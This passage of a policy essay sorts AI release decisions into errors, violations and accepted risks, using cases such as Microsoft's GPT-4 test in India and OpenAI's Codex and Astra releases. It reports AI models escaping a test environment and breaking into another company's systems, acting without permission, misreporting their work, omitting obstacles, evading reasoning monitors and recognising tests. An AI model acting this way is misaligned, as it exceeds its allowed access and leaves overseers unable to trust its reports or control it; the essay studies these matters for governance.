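Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India in 2022 may be a clearer case of a violation. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review models above agreed capability levels before first release or later deployment. It also says GPT-4 went through this review.

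Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an investigation by *The New Yorker* that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The magazine reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users of its search engine, Bing, without telling them, and that the company bypassed the board and went against OpenAI's advice.

Both accounts could be true, since the board might have reviewed GPT-4 before the public launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023 but not before the earlier test. Semafor quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing the chatbot. His statement could also be true if it refers to the public launch.

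Some evidence suggests that Microsoft knew of the hazard, at least by the public launch. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about moving too early, because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. After the launch, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered similar behavior months earlier.

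If the people who approved the test knew that they needed the board's permission, the violation was deliberate. If they thought that a limited test in one country didn't count as a deployment, it was unintended. If the board's rules didn't cover such tests, there was no violation. To find out which is true, an investigator would have to identify who approved the test and ask them, or read what they wrote at the time.

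### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's own rules?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a public document, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each of two levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

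A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High cybersecurity rating requires special safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place. These safeguards mainly concern use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, where a misaligned model with hacking skills might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere.

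OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only when a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the framework's wording is ambiguous and that OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

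How to classify the release depends on what the framework required and on a further fact:

| The framework required the safeguards for | Further fact | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Every model rated High in cybersecurity | The decision-makers knew this | Violation |
| Every model rated High in cybersecurity | They sincerely read it differently | Unintended violation |
| Only those with long-range autonomy too | The model had it, but the tests missed it | Unintended violation caused by an error |
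| Only those with long-range autonomy too | The model lacked it | No breach |

OpenAI can't have overlooked the wording altogether, because the system card discusses it. By the day of the release, the company knew that people could read the framework as requiring the safeguards. It may have sincerely believed its own reading, but its critics pointed out that it could have amended the framework before the release.

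The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that a US government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex find new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the centre's experts were using the model, and a model that can work for a long time under supervision might not be able to do so unsupervised.

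The argument resumed in July 2026, after two later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Their autonomy shows that a developer who relies on a model's lack of autonomy needs to keep checking for it, although it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous five months earlier.

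Several experts also thought that the July incident met the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording was again a problem, because it refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the flaws the models had used might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models were Critical. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time.

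### The model OpenAI shelved

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave the explanation quoted in the title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

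Here the decision-makers knew of a hazard and declined to accept it, but it is less clear whether a rule required them to. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. That sounds more like a judgement than a fixed limit. Releasing the model would have been a violation if "the bar" was a written threshold, but an accepted risk if it was a judgement.

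OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is consistent with its promise after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a launch. But the cancellation followed a summer of security incidents and public calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down, so the promise may have made little difference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

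OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discloses weaknesses in the model. It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

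Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may do it less often than GPT-6.1, but the quoted passages compare it only with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly knew of these weaknesses and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Thezvi doubts that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most, but objects only to the risk and doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. Of the decisions described here, this one best fits the description of a risk accepted within the rules. That doesn't make it wrong, because every release carries some risk and GPT-6.2 may be worth it.

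### Matching remedies to releases

If the usual advice holds for AI companies, each category needs its own remedy:

| Category | Remedy | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Better evaluations and reporting | A sycophancy test before the GPT-4o update | A model may behave differently in tests |
| Unintended violation | Clearer rules | A definition of "deployment" that covers small trials | Somebody has to foresee the unclear case |
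| Violation | Audits, penalties and protection for whistleblowers | An auditor checks that the safety board approved the test in India | Auditors need internal documents |
| Accepted risk within the rules | New or stricter rules | A limit on how often a model may misreport its work | The hazard may be hard to measure |

Developers can respond to the GPT-4o update with better evaluations, but these may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use will make its developers too confident, however carefully they read the results. They can partly compensate by releasing a model to a small group first, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o update, and by monitoring how it behaves in real use.

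Improving reporting would also require changing how decision-makers use the reports. The people who approved the GPT-4o update heard the testers' doubts but gave more weight to quantitative results. A company could require anyone who overrules a tester to write down why. It could also give uneasy testers a few days to produce an example of the harm they suspect. Either measure would leave a record of what the decision-makers knew.

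Such records would make violations easier to establish. The reported bypassing of the safety board became widely known through interviews and leaked or shared documents, and whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to provide both. Lawsuits can also help establish violations, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that show who received a warning. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings.

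Penalties are harder to rely on, because the evidence that they deter firms in general is weak and the amounts here may be too small to matter. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines that could run into millions of dollars. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A $10 million fine would be less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of that. Publicity, or an order to withdraw a model, would probably worry the company more.

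SB 53 also shows why violations and accepted risks need different laws. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Violating the framework is therefore illegal, but a developer can still legally accept a risk by promising less. Johnston described the law as setting a low floor: a developer must adopt a safety plan of its choice, may change it when it needs to, and must not violate it or lie about it. According to Nolan's July article, the European Union's AI Act has also required developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a policy since August 2025.

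Stricter rules could limit the hazard or restrict what decision-makers may take into account. OpenAI has accepted a rule of the second type. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The most important, in the group's view, is that directors deciding on safety and security may consider only the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. A director who let profits influence such a decision would break this rule, so some accepted risks would become violations. Proving a violation would require showing what the director was thinking, which was also hard to do with pilots.

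One remedy could work on several categories. A company could set up its computers so that nobody can release a model, even for a small trial, until the safety board has approved it electronically. This would have stopped the reported test in India whether the staff had ignored, forgotten or misunderstood the rule. In that respect it resembles an alcohol interlock. It would not address a risk that the board itself accepted. If executives could override it, its effect would also depend on their motives.

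### Do developers keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the broadest independent check among the studies considered here, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. Twelve got credit for advancing research on AI safety, but only five for reporting safety evaluations and two for empowering their trust and safety teams.

A company could miss a point because it did nothing or because it published nothing, so these scores measure openness as well as conduct. They also don't distinguish a company that decided to ignore a commitment from one that neglected it. The study recommends that future commitments be clearly defined, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. Clear definitions would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex too, because people can't count violations of a rule while they disagree about what it means.

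High scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Joining early may have encouraged companies to keep their promises, or those that already meant to keep them may have joined first.

### How far does the evidence transfer?

Releases are rare compared with car journeys or flights. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, whereas cockpit observers could watch thousands of flights. Five releases without a serious problem can't rule out even a 40 per cent risk per release, because at that risk the chance of all five going well would still be 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

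There are also too few developers to test whether errors and violations form separate patterns. With 16 companies, researchers could confidently distinguish a correlation between the two from zero only if it were about .5 or larger. Some correlations in driving studies were smaller, so a study of AI companies could easily miss a similar one.

Feedback is also weak, though how weak depends on the hazard. OpenAI recognized the sycophancy within days because many people were talking to the model. Misreporting is harder to detect, since users may never find out what the model left out of its account of its work. Hazards that appear only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed for much longer. Executives who saw nothing go wrong might conclude that their precautions were excessive, as a pilot might after surviving several flights through cloud.

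The largest difference from driving is that developers write many of their own rules. A developer that breaks one can call it ambiguous and promise to reword it, which a driver can't do with a speed limit. Suppose one company forbids the release of any model that misreports its work in more than 1 per cent of tasks, while a competitor has no such limit, and both release a model that does so in 2 per cent. The first company commits a violation and the second accepts a risk, but their users face the same danger. A regulator who only counted violations would penalize the company with the better rule and encourage others to keep their promises vague. It would be fairer to compare what each company knew about its model and what harm followed.

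The definition of a violation also includes departures from practices that people regard as necessary for safety, even unwritten ones. Aviation and medicine have had decades to agree on such practices, but AI companies have had only a few years. A critic may therefore call a decision a violation when the company considers it reasonable.

Finally, competitors probably influence an AI company more directly than other motorists influence a driver. Drivers who believe that everyone speeds are more inclined to speed themselves. Competitors' conduct similarly affects what seems normal to a developer, but a developer that delays a model may also lose customers to them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said that the model had beaten a leading Anthropic model on a test of professional work, and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. Two months earlier, the heads of both companies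 had supported slowing down. The research on social norms suggests that restraint by one company could make restraint by others more likely, but with so few companies, one that refuses to slow down could undo the effect.
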